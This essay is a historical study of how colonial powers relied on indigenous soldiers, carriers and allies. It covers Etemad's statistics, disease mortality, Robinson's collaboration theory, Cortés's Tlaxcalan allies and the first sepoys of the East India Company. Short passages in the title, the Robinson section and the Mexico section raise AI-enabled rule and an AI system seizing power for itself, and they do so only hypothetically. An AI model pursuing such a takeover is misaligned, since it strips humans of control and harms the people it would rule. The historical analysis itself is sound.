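# Indigenous troops and local collaborators in colonial conquest, and whether AI would make such help unnecessary

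## Who fought in the colonial armies

Between the mid-eighteenth century and the First World War, a few European states took control of most of southern Asia and nearly all of Africa. They did so with very few Europeans. Most of the men who fought the battles and held the forts were Asians and Africans serving in colonial armies, the standing forces that a colonial power raised and commanded overseas. These armies usually had European officers and a locally recruited rank and file. An Indian infantryman was called a sepoy, an African soldier in East Africa an askari, and a local infantryman in French service a tirailleur.

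The economic historian Bouda Etemad titled one part of his book *Possessing the World* (2007) "Asia and Africa Conquered by… Themselves". In a lecture, *Costs of the second European expansion (18th-20th centuries)*, he estimated that the European colonial armies had about 500,000 men around 1913, 70 per cent of them local recruits. Fewer than 160,000 were European officers and soldiers, in colonies with hundreds of millions of inhabitants. Belgium had fewer than 450 European officers in the Congo, which had 11 million people, and the Netherlands had about 10,000 European soldiers in the East Indies (today's Indonesia), which had 50 million.

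The local share varied widely around the average. About two thirds of the 500,000 men were in India. In Britain's African regiments the local share was above 90 per cent. It was also close to 90 per cent in India in 1850, when the British had nearly finished conquering the subcontinent and had 350,000 men under arms there. The Dutch relied more on Europeans, who made up around 40 per cent of the army that conquered the Indonesian islands between 1830 and 1913. Etemad names two conquests in Asia and Africa that European troops carried out almost alone: Algeria and South-West Africa (now Namibia).

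Conquest on these terms was cheap for Europe. Etemad counted about 150 European campaigns in Asia and Africa in the second half of the nineteenth century. British campaigns cost an average of 20 million dollars of the time, and French ones about 30 million. All the campaigns together cost between 3 and 4 billion, which he puts in the lecture at 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of the colonial powers' gross national product. Colonial subjects paid much of this through their own taxes. Expensive exceptions included the South African War of 1899–1902, which British taxpayers paid for, and Italy's Ethiopian campaign of 1935–36, which was ruinous for the Italian state.

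All these totals rest on patchy records. Reviewers of Etemad's book welcomed the effort, but one called the subject "statistically slippery" and another advised historians to consult the book "judiciously". Even if the 70 per cent figure is off by a few points either way, Europeans were a minority in their own armies almost everywhere they conquered without intending to settle.

### Soldiers, allies, carriers and clerks

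Etemad's 70 per cent covers only regular soldiers. Regulars enlisted, drew pay, wore uniforms, carried employer-issued weapons and, at best, retired on a pension. Their employer could also send them abroad, so "local" recruitment often meant recruiting in one conquered country to conquer the next. The British used Indian troops in Burma, China, Egypt, Afghanistan and East Africa, and the French used Algerian tirailleurs in Senegal, Indochina, Tunisia and Morocco.

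Allied forces fought beside the colonial army but were not part of it. They served under their own leaders for a battle or a campaign and then went home, as the peoples who joined Hernán Cortés against the Aztecs did. Because they do not appear on the army's muster rolls, a count of regulars understates how much of the fighting local people did, and for Mexico it would miss nearly all of local people's fighting.

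Carriers moved the food, ammunition and baggage, and they could outnumber the soldiers. In the East African campaign of the First World War, the Allies had about four carriers for every soldier and the Germans about seven, according to *Malaria's contribution to World War One*. Colonial governments often forced men into this work. They never seriously considered Europeans for it, because a European carrier would have cost far more and, as Etemad notes, would have died sooner.

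Local civilians helped too. Bankers lent money, and officials knew what each district could pay in tax. Others served as clerks, interpreters, diplomats and informants. The historians Jane Burbank and Frederick Cooper, whom Bührer, Eichmann and colleagues quote in *Cooperation and Empire*, write that rulers of empires "could never send out enough governors, generals and tax collectors" to run the territory they had taken. They had to rely on the skills and authority of people already there.

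"Local cooperation" is a convenient name for all this help, provided it covers coerced as well as willing help. A sepoy who enlisted for good pay and a villager whom soldiers forced to carry loads both made conquest possible.

### Why Europeans did not send their own men

The first reason was disease. Philip Curtin (1961), in *The White Man's Grave*, estimated that Europeans newly arrived on the West African coast in the later eighteenth century usually died at a rate of 300 to 700 per thousand in their first year. Among those who survived, the rate fell to 80 to 120 per thousand a year, still several times the rate in tropical Asia or America.

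Malaria and yellow fever caused most of the deaths. Almost anyone who spent a year on the coast was bitten by an infective mosquito, and the local malaria parasite, *Plasmodium falciparum*, is among the deadliest. African children caught it soon after birth. Many died in infancy, and the survivors acquired a working immunity that lasted as long as mosquitoes kept reinfecting them. Yellow fever is much less serious in children than in adults, and one attack protects for life. African adults therefore had protection from childhood infections that European newcomers lacked. Curtin accepted that inherited blood traits such as the sickle-cell trait might contribute, but he held that the striking immunities were overwhelmingly acquired.

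Nineteenth-century Europeans concluded instead that race explained the difference in death rates. Writers who believed that God had created the races separately used the difference as central evidence. *Statistics and the reinterpretation of black bodies* recounts that Alexander Tulloch, the officer who compiled the British army's health statistics, decided from the deaths of black soldiers in the West Indies that Africans were unsuited to life outside Africa.

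The best evidence for what happened to the soldiers themselves is still the official *Statistical reports on the sickness, mortality, & invaliding, among the troops*, which Tulloch, Marshall and Balfour published in 1840. The *Medico-Chirurgical Review* (1840) printed a long digest of their findings. Over eighteen years in the Sierra Leone command, disease killed 483 of every thousand white soldiers annually. It killed about 30 per thousand annually among black soldiers in the same command, most of them Africans whom the navy had freed from slave ships.

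At the mouth of the Gambia in 1825, white soldiers died at a far higher rate than black soldiers. A detachment of 108 white soldiers landed there in late May, and 87 of them were dead by 21 September. About 91 more had been waiting offshore on a transport ship because the barracks had no room for them, and none of them had died. The army landed them once the deaths had made room, and another 73 men from the combined garrison had died by 21 December. The army then sent about 200 more. Over the whole period, a detachment of 40 to 50 black soldiers lost one man.

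These figures somewhat overstate the usual danger. Many of the white soldiers were offenders who had volunteered for Africa in place of a punishment, and they drank heavily and had poor food and lodging. Epidemics in 1825 and 1826 also raised the average, and without the Gambia the rate for Sierra Leone would have been nearer 350. But recruits of good character did not live much longer. The army sent 103 of them to the Isles de Loss, a small group of rocky islands with no swamps and no liquor for sale, and after eighteen months 62 were dead and 21 had gone home as invalids. From the end of 1829, the garrison of the Sierra Leone command consisted of black soldiers and a few European sergeants.

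The black troops mostly escaped the fever, but they were not healthy. Their death rate of thirty per thousand was at least twice that of other soldiers serving in their native countries, and smallpox in particular killed many of them.

European soldiers died at higher rates in the colonies than at home, and the difference was greatest in West Africa. Etemad divides the death rate of European soldiers in a colony by that of soldiers in barracks at home. In the 1830s this ratio was about 30 for British troops on the West African coast and almost 5 for those in Bengal. For French troops in Algeria between 1837 and 1846 it was about 4, according to *The Geographical Distribution of Health and Disease*, a mid-nineteenth-century survey. During the conquest of India, illness caused 94 per cent of deaths in the British army there, and combat caused the other 6 per cent.

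| Group and place | Years | Deaths per thousand a year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| White enlisted men, West African coast | 1819–36 | 483 | Curtin |
| White officers, West African coast | 1819–36 | 209 | Curtin |
| Black soldiers, Sierra Leone command | 18 years to 1836 | about 30 | *Medico-Chirurgical Review* |
| White soldiers, Bengal | 1849 | 61 | *The Geographical Distribution of Health and Disease* |
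| Infantry of the line, United Kingdom | ten years to 1846 | 18 | *The Geographical Distribution of Health and Disease* |
| Royal Navy, West African squadron | 1825–45 | 65 | Curtin |
| Royal Navy, West African squadron | 1858–67 | 27 | Curtin |
| European officials, Gold Coast | 1881–97 | 76 | Curtin |
| European officials, Lagos | 1881–97 | 53 | Curtin |

Popular accounts often credit quinine with opening Africa to conquest, and they are partly right. Quinine is the active substance in cinchona bark, which Europeans had used against fevers since the seventeenth century. British doctors lost faith in the bark after the 1790s because they did not distinguish malaria, which it treats, from yellow fever, which it doesn't. They turned to bleeding and mercury instead. Doctors on the coast took twenty to fifty ounces of blood at the start of a fever from patients already anaemic from malaria,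 and Curtin thinks the treatment caused some of the deaths.

The turning point was a British expedition up the Niger in 1841–42. It was a medical disaster that killed 35 per cent of the Europeans, but one of its surgeons, T. R. H. Thomson, went on experimenting and found that six to ten grains of quinine a day gave the best protection. By the end of 1848 the army's medical department was recommending daily quinine to the West African governors. In 1854 another expedition went further up the river than any Europeans had before and returned without a death.

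The navy's death rate off West Africa fell by more than half over these years. Quinine was probably the largest cause, though Curtin warns that nobody can separate its effect from that of the other reforms of the 1840s, when doctors gave up heavy bleeding and mercury and captains anchored further from shore. At the end of the century, European officials on the coast still died at a rate of 50 to 80 per thousand, high enough to discourage sending a European army. *Colonialism, malaria, and the decolonization of global health* reports that when Britain declared the Gold Coast a colony in 1874, the first three candidates for governor turned the post down because of the health risks, and the man who accepted it died of malaria within the month.

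Quinine let a small number of officers, officials and traders survive in places where they would earlier have died, but it did not make it sensible to replace local soldiers with Europeans. According to Etemad, European soldiers in Asia and sub-Saharan Africa were still dying at 2.6 times the rate of local men in the same armies in the second half of the century. Etemad also plays down quinine's importance, and the dates support him. The population under colonial rule grew from about 25 million in 1760 to more than 200 million in 1830, before anyone took quinine regularly.

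Local troops suffered deaths from disease that Europeans avoided. In the East African campaign of the First World War, African and Indian soldiers caught malaria less often than Europeans, but more of them died of it because they far outnumbered the Europeans. British orders for preventive quinine did not cover African and Indian soldiers.

Few Europeans wanted to go to the tropics. By Etemad's count, 92 per cent of the 68 million people who left Europe between 1500 and 1940 went to the Americas and the Pacific, and less than 5 per cent went to regions where disease sharply raised their risk of death. Those who went to these regions were mostly poor men without work, or officers and merchants who hoped to be promoted or make a fortune before they caught a fever.

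Ulbe Bosma (2009), in *European colonial soldiers in the nineteenth century*, finds that more than six million European soldiers took part in nineteenth-century empire-building, and that migration statistics consistently left them out. His total is far larger than Etemad's figure of fewer than 160,000 for 1913 because it counts everyone who served over a century, in a wider set of empires. Turnover was enormous, so Europe could not keep many of the soldiers it sent in place. To keep 7,000 European soldiers in the East Indies in the first half of the century, the Dutch had to send about 1,500 new ones every year, more than a fifth of the force. A British regiment of 705 men in India went through 2,170 in sixteen years.

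In the mid-nineteenth century, a European soldier cost three times as much in India as at home. A Senegalese or Indochinese tirailleur cost about 25 per cent less than a French soldier in the 1870s, and about half as much by the end of the century.

All of this depended on men being willing to enlist. India already had a military labour market, in which men served as soldiers for whichever employer offered the best terms. The Mughal emperors had recruited from it before the British did, and Etemad compares the regions that specialised in soldiering to Switzerland, which exported mercenaries for centuries. The East India Company, the British trading company that conquered India, paid relatively well and on time. In Africa the pay was poorer, and plunder made up part of the reward. Etemad also stresses that nationalism barely existed in Asia before the end of the nineteenth century or in Africa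 before the First World War, so a man from one group saw no treason in fighting another. This explains why men had little reason to refuse, but one has to look at particular armies to understand why they accepted and why they stayed under fire.

### Robinson's theory of collaboration

The British historian Ronald Robinson developed a general theory from these facts in a 1972 essay. Most earlier theorists had looked for the causes of empire inside Europe, in its capital markets or its diplomacy. Robinson thought they had neglected the causes outside Europe. He wanted to know how "a handful of European pro-consuls" had managed the varied societies of Asia and Africa, and how small nationalist elites had later persuaded them to leave.

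He starts from the premise that an imperial power had limited men and money for any one territory, and that its voters or ministers objected when it spent more. It could win a battle with what it had, but could not police every village, collect every tax or settle every land dispute. For that it needed mediators whom others already obeyed and who knew where the revenue came from.

The mediators had to want something in return, and they usually did. A prince might want troops, a merchant protected trade, a chief support against a rival, and an official his old job under a new ruler. Tanja Bührer's chapter in *Cooperation and Empire* describes how the first British envoys to the southern Indian state of Hyderabad came seeking the cooperation of its ruler, the Nizam. He would work with them only if they supplied troops that he could use against his Indian enemies, so each side got help that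 it could not have provided as easily itself.

The theory also holds that a mediator was useful to the foreigners only while his own people still listened to him. If the foreigners demanded too much tax or labour, or interfered too openly with religion and land, he had to refuse them or lose his following, and without a following he had nothing to offer them. His position therefore limited what the colonial government could demand. It also shaped how the government ruled, because working through princes required different policies from working through landlords or village chiefs.

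The same reasoning applies to the end of empire. Colonial rule lasted while enough influential people found the bargain worth keeping, and it failed when they shifted their support elsewhere and the rulers could not replace them on acceptable terms. The rulers sometimes brought this on themselves. Colonial governments replaced chiefs and other traditional partners with a salaried bureaucracy and so lost contact with the people they ruled, which Bührer and colleagues count among the main causes of decolonisation.

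Bührer and colleagues also concede that Robinson's thesis may have been, to some extent, a truism. A few thousand foreigners obviously cannot run a country of millions on their own. The theory is useful only if it explains differences between cases. Conquest should be harder where partners are scarce, and rule should become unstable when partners defect. Both predictions could be false, and they can be checked against the history of particular conquests.

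### The quarrel over the word

Robinson probably meant "collaboration" as a neutral word, but most readers outside the English-speaking world don't take it that way. In France and Germany it recalls people who worked with the Nazi occupiers, and in former colonies nationalist historians have used it more or less openly to mean treason. Bührer and colleagues object that these historians judge people by their loyalty to nations that did not yet exist. A Bengali clerk in 1770 could not have betrayed India to the British, because India was not yet a nation.

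Critics also object that Robinson wrote mostly about high politics and bargains between elites, and said much less about ordinary soldiers, interpreters, women, or people with no access to power. They add that he treated colonisers and colonised as two separate sides negotiating with each other, although many people moved between the two or belonged fully to neither.

The objection about coercion deserves more weight than either, because help that looked voluntary on paper was often forced. European agents wanted signed statements of consent from local leaders to show to rival powers and their own governments, and they frequently got them by force. When cooperation failed, the colonial state usually tried to compel it. Force and bargaining could also occur together at different levels of a society. A chief might make a deal that benefited him by supplying his subjects' labour. A theory about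 bargains between leaders can easily overlook the subjects who worked as porters.

Historians have proposed several replacements. Colin Newbury preferred to speak of patrons and clients, which suits early encounters, when Europeans often entered a local order as the junior party. Bührer and colleagues find this model too narrow because it covers only unequal and pre-modern relationships. They favour "cooperation", which fits partners of equal or unequal standing and implies that even the weaker one had something to bargain with. They admit that the word sounds friendly. Used carelessly, it describes exploitation as teamwork, and they reject even "forced cooperation" as too mild a term for slavery.

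They reserve "collaboration" for people who chose to serve the newcomers while knowing that this would wreck the existing order. Their example is Ghulam Husain Khan, whose family had served the Mughals and the rulers of Bengal. He offered his services to the British in the 1770s, although he described in detail how the Company's corruption was draining Bengal of its wealth. The distinction is reasonable, but it requires knowing what a person foresaw, and few sepoys or carriers left any account of that. It is safer to call anyone who worked with the conqueror a "collaborator", without judging their loyalty, and to ask separately how free they were to refuse.

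It is unclear how much Indigenous troops and local collaborators decided the outcome of colonial conquests. Etemad gives weapons technology a small role, whereas *The age of intra-African migration* credits inventions such as the machine gun with a definitive military edge over most African societies. Organisation and money may also have mattered. Historians could weigh these explanations by comparing conquests in which local help was plentiful with those in which it was scarce. It is also unclear whether conquerors will always need such help. Europeans needed local people because they could not supply enough soldiers, carriers, tax collectors and informants of their own. If AI systems could do that work, a human ruler who commanded them, or an AI system seizing power for itself, might not have to bargain with anyone.

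## Indigenous allies in the Spanish conquest of Mexico, 1519–1521

In 1519 the Aztec Empire covered much of central Mexico. Its subject city-states paid tribute to Tenochtitlan, an island city in a lake where Mexico City now stands. The University of Idaho's *Aztec Empire in 1519* puts the city's population at about 200,000, as many as Paris had. Hernán Cortés landed on the Gulf coast that April with about 500 Spaniards, and the last Aztec ruler surrendered to him in August 1521. By the final siege, only about one in a hundred of the attackers was Spanish. The rest were allied forces from rival city-states, under their own leaders. Popular accounts nonetheless present the conquest as a few hundred men overthrowing an empire, and some writers cite it as a precedent for an AI takeover.

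Historians were slow to give these allies much credit. Scholars who defended Spanish rule and post-colonial scholars who condemned it both played them down, according to StrategyPage's review of *Indian Conquistadors*. The book, which Matthew and Oudijk edited in 2007, collects studies of the allies, some based on pictures the allies painted themselves.

### The landing and the first allies

The anthropologist Ross Hassig (2016), in *Timing and the Conquest of Mexico*, counts about 450 men in the landing force. The University of Idaho gives the number as about 500 soldiers, plus 200 to 300 Cuban and African slaves who carried and cooked for them. They had 16 horses and 10 cannon.

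The Totonacs, who lived on this coast and paid tribute to the Aztecs, were the first to join, and Cortés promised to help them. He could negotiate because he had an interpreter, Malintzin, whom the Spaniards called Doña Marina. She was born a noble, spoke Nahuatl, the language of central Mexico, and had lived among Maya speakers. She also knew the formal Nahuatl of the court, so Aztec nobles took her more seriously. She had little choice about the work at first, because a Maya lord had given her to the Spaniards along with other women.

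In mid-August Cortés left a third of his men on the coast and marched inland with about 300 Spaniards, 40 or 50 Totonac warriors and 200 porters.

### Why Tlaxcala fought the Spaniards and then joined them

Aztec territory surrounded Tlaxcala, a confederacy of four provinces that had fought the Aztecs for decades and was losing. When Cortés reached its border in September, he was travelling with Totonacs, whom the Tlaxcalans knew as Aztec tributaries. The Tlaxcalans placed a small party in his path, apparently to see what he would do. His horsemen attacked it, and a hidden Tlaxcalan army then attacked them. Modern accounts usually put that army at about 3,000 men, but according to HistoryNet, such numbers are approximations by conquistadors who exaggerated in the hope of rewards.

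About three weeks of fighting followed. The Tlaxcalans had far more men, but only those in front could use their weapons. Spanish crossbows, harquebuses (early muskets) and falconets (light cannon) tore gaps in their lines, but the Spaniards had too few men to risk a counterattack and exploit them. The Spaniards lost more than 45 men, all their remaining horses were wounded, and they were running out of food. Hassig thinks the Tlaxcalans could have destroyed them simply by continuing to fight.

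The Tlaxcalans made peace instead. Hassig attributes this to how armies in central Mexico fought. Both sides had similar weapons and stood in close formation, so neither could easily break the other's line. A side that broke through could send men into the gap and attack from the flank. The Spaniards could open gaps, and Tlaxcala had the men to send through them. To the Tlaxcalans, then, Cortés commanded a small force of specialists who could be useful in a war Tlaxcala was already fighting.

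Tlaxcala's rulers were divided over whether to fight Cortés or ally with him. In *Xicotencatl*, a study of the Tlaxcalan general, Hassig describes a rivalry between two provinces. Xicotencatl's province controlled the army, and he wanted to keep fighting. Maxixcatl, who ruled the province with the main market, wanted an alliance. The ruling council ordered Xicotencatl four times to stop, and he gave in only when part of his army withdrew. Cortés knew at least that the Tlaxcalans were giving him mixed messages. In a letter that the American Historical Association reprints in *Cortes Meets Xicotencatl Tlaxcala Chief*, he complained that they had blamed the first attack on communities acting without permission, and had then attacked him again.

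The rulers sealed the alliance as they would have with any neighbour, by giving their daughters to the Spanish captains. The attack on Cholula that followed also served Tlaxcala. The city had changed sides from Tlaxcala to the Aztecs a year or two before, and Cortés massacred its leaders in a courtyard. The Spaniards said they had discovered a plot involving a hidden Aztec army. Hassig finds no evidence for this army and doubts that one could have arrived in time. He thinks the Tlaxcalans suggested the attack, both to test their new partners and to recover a lost ally. This is an inference from who gained, since no Tlaxcalan of 1519 left an account of the council's reasons. But it explains why Cortés went to Cholula, which was not on the route to Tenochtitlan.

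According to Publishers Weekly's review of *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, the historian Matthew Restall argues that the conquest was in many respects a civil war among indigenous peoples, because the allies so outnumbered the Spaniards. "Civil war" describes the fighting better than the outcome, since the indigenous victors did not end up ruling Mexico.

### Defeat and a second bargain

The Aztec ruler Moctezuma admitted Cortés and a few thousand Tlaxcalans to Tenochtitlan on 8 November 1519. Within a week Cortés had seized Moctezuma, and he governed through him for months. The arrangement collapsed in the spring of 1520. Cortés had exceeded his orders, so the governor of Cuba sent a larger force under Pánfilo de Narváez to bring him back. Cortés went to the coast with 266 men, defeated Narváez, largely through bribery, and took over his troops. Meanwhile, the 80 Spaniards who had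 stayed in the capital massacred unarmed Aztecs at a festival, and the city rose against them.

Cortés returned in June with about 2,000 Tlaxcalans and 1,300 Spaniards, his largest Spanish force so far. The Aztecs trapped him in his quarters, and he broke out on the night of 30 June. Hassig puts the losses at more than 860 Spaniards and 1,000 Tlaxcalans, though other estimates of the Tlaxcalan dead reach about 4,000. Fewer than 500 Spaniards survived, all wounded, and they had lost every cannon.

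Cortés's forces retreated to Tlaxcala. Fitch (2004), in *The Reconquest of Mexico*, describes an uncertain welcome, with the Spaniards complaining that they had to buy food and water with the gold they had saved. Xicotencatl argued for ending the alliance. The council renewed it but asked for more than before, including lordship over the cities of Huejotzingo, Cholula and Tepeaca. Part of the evidence for these terms comes from Diego Muñoz Camargo, who wrote a history of Tlaxcala in the 1580s, when Tlaxcalans had an interest in remembering generous promises. Still, the larger demands are plausible, because Cortés needed Tlaxcala more than ever.

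### The siege of Tenochtitlan

Cortés spent the next months attacking towns near Tlaxcala that were allied with the Aztecs, beginning with Tepeaca. At the end of December he marched back towards the lake with a Tlaxcalan army. Ixtlilxochitl, who claimed the throne of Texcoco, the second city of the empire, went with him. The reigning king fled to Tenochtitlan, and Texcoco became the attackers' base. Bueno Bravo (2015) distinguishes between groups that supported Cortés from the beginning and those, like Ixtlilxochitl's faction, that deserted the Aztecs later. Each desertion gave Cortés more men and deprived the Aztecs of tribute and support.

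Hassig took the figures below mostly from Spanish accounts.

| Stage | Spaniards | Indigenous allies |
|---|---|---|
| Landing, April 1519 | about 450 | none yet |
| March inland, August 1519 | about 300 | 40–50 warriors, 200 porters |
| End of the fighting with Tlaxcala, September 1519 | about 250 | fewer than 100 warriors, about 200 porters |
| Return to Tenochtitlan, June 1520 | about 1,300 | about 2,000 warriors |
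| After the flight, July 1520 | fewer than 500 | unknown |
| Start of the siege, May 1521 | about 600 in three land columns, plus men on the ships | 60,000–75,000 warriors |

The Spanish numbers are fairly reliable because the companies were small and their members knew one another, but the allied numbers are much less so. Hassig writes elsewhere of "hundreds of thousands" of allies, while a ruler of Tlaxcala estimated that only 20,000 were at the siege. Even by the ruler's count, Spaniards made up less than a twentieth of the army.

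Cortés had too few men to simply give orders to his allies. Hassig thinks indigenous leaders were in command whenever large armies took the field, and the timing of the campaigns supports this view. Central Mexican states fought between December and April, when the harvest was in and farmers were free to serve. In 1519 and 1520 Cortés had acted mostly outside this season, when his opponents had few men under arms. Once he depended on a large allied army, he had to wait for the season to begin.

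Just before the siege, Cortés hanged Xicotencatl for desertion. Conquistadors later said that the general marched his army for three days to Texcoco and slipped away home the same night. Hassig doubts this story. Cortés never mentioned the execution in his letters, and he did not punish other allies who left. Maxixcatl had died some months earlier and a boy had succeeded him, so Xicotencatl was about to become the strongest man in Tlaxcala. His death removed that risk for Cortés and suited a rival Tlaxcalan commander, who may have encouraged it. If Hassig is right, Cortés kept the alliance together by taking sides in Tlaxcalan politics.

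The assault began on 22 May along the causeways that joined the island to the shore. On 30 June the Aztecs captured 68 Spaniards in one battle, and many of the allies went home. Enough stayed or came back for the siege to continue. By then the usual war season was long over and the allies' fields needed work. Hassig thinks Cortés pressed them to go on because he knew, as they did not, that hurricanes would soon stop the ships that brought his gunpowder, and that none would come until winter. Powder ran so low inside the city that he let one of his men build a catapult, but it failed because it threw its stones straight up. On 13 August the crew of a Spanish ship caught Cuauhtemoc, the Aztec ruler, as he fled in a canoe.

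### What the Spaniards and the allies each contributed

The Spaniards had steel, horses, guns and crossbows, and the Aztecs had no equivalent. Restall thinks these kept the Spaniards alive until help came but could not have conquered anything by themselves. The defeat of June 1520 supports him. Cortés had more Spaniards than at any earlier point, with cannon and horses, and he still could not hold a few buildings in Tenochtitlan. Eleven months later, a smaller Spanish contingent with at least ten times as many allies as in June 1520 began the siege that took the city. Other things had changed too, so the comparison can't show that the additional allies alone made the difference.

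The allies also needed the Spaniards. Tlaxcala had fought the Aztecs for decades before the Spaniards arrived, and was losing. Even in the last weeks of the siege, Aztec armies were beating the allied armies wherever Spanish guns were absent. The Spaniards and their allies therefore hid some Spanish gunners, dressed in local clothing, among the allied warriors. When the Aztecs attacked, the gunners broke up the Aztec formation and the warriors charged. Hassig concludes that the Aztec armies remained superior when they did not face gunpowder weapons.

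The attackers used thirteen brigantines, small sailing ships with oars, against the Aztec canoes, which could attack men on the causeways from both sides and bring food and water into the city. The brigantines, each about 42 feet long and carrying a small cannon called a falconet, drove the canoes off and cut the supply line. At first they could protect only the side of a causeway that they could reach, so the attackers dug gaps in the causeways to let them through and guard both sides. Martín López, a Spaniard, directed the building, but Tlaxcalans cut and shaped the timber. Porters then carried it over the mountains, and labourers dug a canal to float the finished ships to the lake.

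*The Abandonment of the Amerindian allies and the new plan* quotes the anthropologist Eric Wolf on what else the allies did. They supplied most of the infantry and paddled the canoes that covered the brigantines. They also provided and cooked the army's food, kept the road to the coast open and policed captured territory. Wolf credits the victories in battle to Spanish equipment and tactics, but the outcome of the war to indigenous help. Spanish equipment and indigenous help depended closely on each other. The guns needed powder from the ships, and the journey inland took almost three weeks through country that only the allies could hold.

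### How far smallpox decided the war

Narváez's fleet brought smallpox to the coast in the spring of 1520, and the disease reached Tenochtitlan by the autumn. Nobody in central Mexico had been exposed to it before. In Spain nearly everyone caught it in childhood, so most of the Spaniards were immune.

Historians disagree about how many people the smallpox epidemic killed. Hassig puts the toll at about 40 per cent of the population of central Mexico within a year. Francis Brooks called the epidemic a mild attack of the kind that Europe knew, and argued that later writers had copied their stories of mass death from a Franciscan friar, Motolinía. Robert McCaa reviewed the same sources and many others in *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe in the Conquest* (1994), and concluded that Brooks had misread them.

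McCaa found reports of the epidemic that cannot depend on Motolinía. In August 1520, a Spanish judge who had sailed with Narváez wrote that smallpox had done great harm. Several indigenous annals record the epidemic, and those of one town list it as the year's only event, without mentioning the conquest. McCaa also showed that the highest estimate rests on a corrupt text, a version of Motolinía's work edited by someone else, in which more than half the people die in most provinces. In the fuller manuscript, Motolinía wrote that half died in some provinces and somewhat fewer in others. McCaa thinks no exact figure is possible, but he puts mortality several times higher than in Europe and below half overall, close to what Motolinía wrote. His case is stronger than Brooks's, and it means that Hassig's 40 per cent is more precise than the evidence allows.

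So many people died partly because whole households fell ill together and nobody could fetch water or make food. McCaa points to an epidemic among the Hopi of Arizona in 1898–99 to show how much nursing matters. Of 421 patients who accepted care, 24 died. In a settlement half that size that refused care, 163 died.

The military effects of smallpox are harder to judge. It killed Cuitlahuac, the ruler who had driven the Spaniards out, after 80 days on the throne. New Aztec rulers usually secured the loyalty of subject towns by raiding them, but neither Cuitlahuac nor his successor, Cuauhtemoc, had the chance. Cortés won these towns over one at a time. He said that where their lords had died, local nobles asked him to choose the successors, which gave him influence over cities he had not conquered. The conquistador Bernardino Vázquez de Tapia testified in the 1540s that more than a quarter of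 the people had died and that this hastened the end of the fighting. Another conquistador, Bernal Díaz, wrote that Aztec warriors were still too weak to resist when the Spaniards returned to Texcoco. *Smallpox Anecdotes in Motolinía, Gómara and Díaz* compares three chronicles and finds this detail only in Díaz's.

Smallpox also killed the attackers. It reached Tlaxcala before Tenochtitlan and killed Maxixcatl, who had done most for the alliance. Spanish immunity protected about one per cent of the besieging army. The epidemic probably hurt the Aztecs more than their enemies because it struck while they were trying to rebuild authority over their empire. It may have shortened the war, or even made victory possible, but the weakened city still held out for almost three months against tens of thousands of men.

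### What happened to the allies

Many of the allies went on to fight in other Spanish conquests. Laura Matthew's *Memories of Conquest* (2012) follows the Nahua (Nahuatl-speaking), Zapotec and Mixtec warriors who invaded Guatemala and then settled there, in a town now called Ciudad Vieja. Men from the city of Quauhquechollan fought in Guatemala in 1527–29 and recorded the campaign on a painted cloth that includes the earliest surviving maps of the country. Tlaxcalans also settled in northern Mexico as colonists.

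The allies expected rewards, and some received them. In 1535 Charles V gave Tlaxcala the title of city, and it kept its own council. Around 1552 the council commissioned the *Lienzo de Tlaxcala*, a painted cloth nearly five metres high that shows the conquest in 87 scenes, with Tlaxcalan warriors fighting beside the Spaniards throughout. The cloth is evidence of how Tlaxcalans wanted others to remember the war, but it was also a petition, and one copy went to the king. The council feared that the crown would place its people under the *encomienda*, a grant that entitled a Spaniard to the labour and tribute of an indigenous town. Thirty years after the siege, Tlaxcala evidently could not rely on the crown to honour the bargain without a reminder.

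Huejotzingo, which had also fought for Cortés, did worse. Ten years after the siege, it was involved in a court case over what Spanish officials had taken from it. In the Council of Huejotzingo's 1560 *Letter to the King of Spain*, its leaders asked for relief from tribute and reminded the king how willingly they had served. They wrote that they had burned their own temples and that "no one frightened us into it, no one forced us". They had reason to describe their obedience as voluntary because they wanted lower tribute, so the letter is weak evidence that they had acted freely.

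Serving Spain did not protect the allies from disease. McCaa notes that Tlaxcala's population fell catastrophically even though Tlaxcala had chosen the winning side. Waizbort, in *O debate inesgotável*, attributes the collapse of indigenous populations in the sixteenth century to epidemics combined with Spanish violence and the destruction of livelihoods. Each later generation of Tlaxcalans therefore had fewer people to defend its privileges.

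### Why they did not expel the Spaniards

The allies had two good opportunities to destroy the Spanish force. In July 1520 the Tlaxcalans could have killed the fewer than 500 Spaniards who remained, who were wounded and had no cannon. In August 1521 tens of thousands of allied warriors stood in the ruins of Tenochtitlan with perhaps a thousand Spaniards.

Hassig answers that nobody yet saw the war as one between indigenous people and Spaniards. Tlaxcala, the Aztecs and Texcoco had separate interests, and each state judged the newcomers by how useful they were against its rivals. In July 1520, killing the Spaniards would have left Tlaxcala alone against the Aztecs again. A year later the Aztecs were beaten, but the allies still had their old reasons to distrust one another. Tlaxcala, for example, had asked for lordship over Huejotzingo and Cholula, which were on its own side. Any state that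 turned on the Spaniards risked having to fight its neighbours as well. Some rulers also owed their positions to Cortés.

The Indigenous allies could not easily have known what was coming. Conquest in central Mexico usually meant paying tribute to a new overlord and keeping one's own rulers, and the first years of Spanish rule looked much like that. The allies had seen about two thousand Spaniards and could not know how many more would come. Hassig writes that they discovered too late that Cortés did not care about their quarrels. By 1541, when the peoples of western Mexico rose in the Mixtón War, the Spaniards could again raise an army of Nahua allies to put the rebellion down.

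## How the East India Company built an Indian army

The East India Company conquered most of India with men it recruited, drilled and paid itself, though it also fought beside Indian princes. Cortés, by contrast, took Tenochtitlan with armies that belonged to other rulers. The Company had traded in Asia since 1600, and for most of its first 150 years it wanted soldiers only to guard its settlements and goods. It spent little on them, and their quality was poor. A seventeenth-century governor of Bombay described two companies of untrained Indian soldiers as "more like bandits in the woods than military men", as quoted by Robert Johnson in Zürcher's *Fighting for a Living*, a collection on soldiers as workers.

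The French showed the Company what trained Indians could do. In 1746, during a war between France and Britain, 1,100 Europeans and 800 sepoys in French service attacked Madras (now Chennai), the Company's headquarters in south India. The garrison was about 200 barely trained militia, and the town fell. A small French force of Europeans and sepoys then beat the army of the nawab of the Carnatic, the region's Indian ruler. Stringer Lawrence, a British officer, began training sepoys in the same way. By the end of 1748 the Company could send 3,500 of them against Pondicherry, the French headquarters, which the French defended with 3,000 sepoys of their own.

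In 1751 Robert Clive held the captured town of Arcot under siege with about 120 British soldiers and 200 sepoys. By the end, 80 of the British and 120 of the sepoys were left. The next year, at Volconda, a Company force made up almost entirely of Indians took a French battery in a bayonet charge. The historian Channa Wickremesekera thinks such episodes were rare, and that Europeans led the important assaults while sepoys mostly guarded baggage and supply lines. He may be right about these early wars, but the Company still needed sepoys for guard duty because it had no Europeans to spare.

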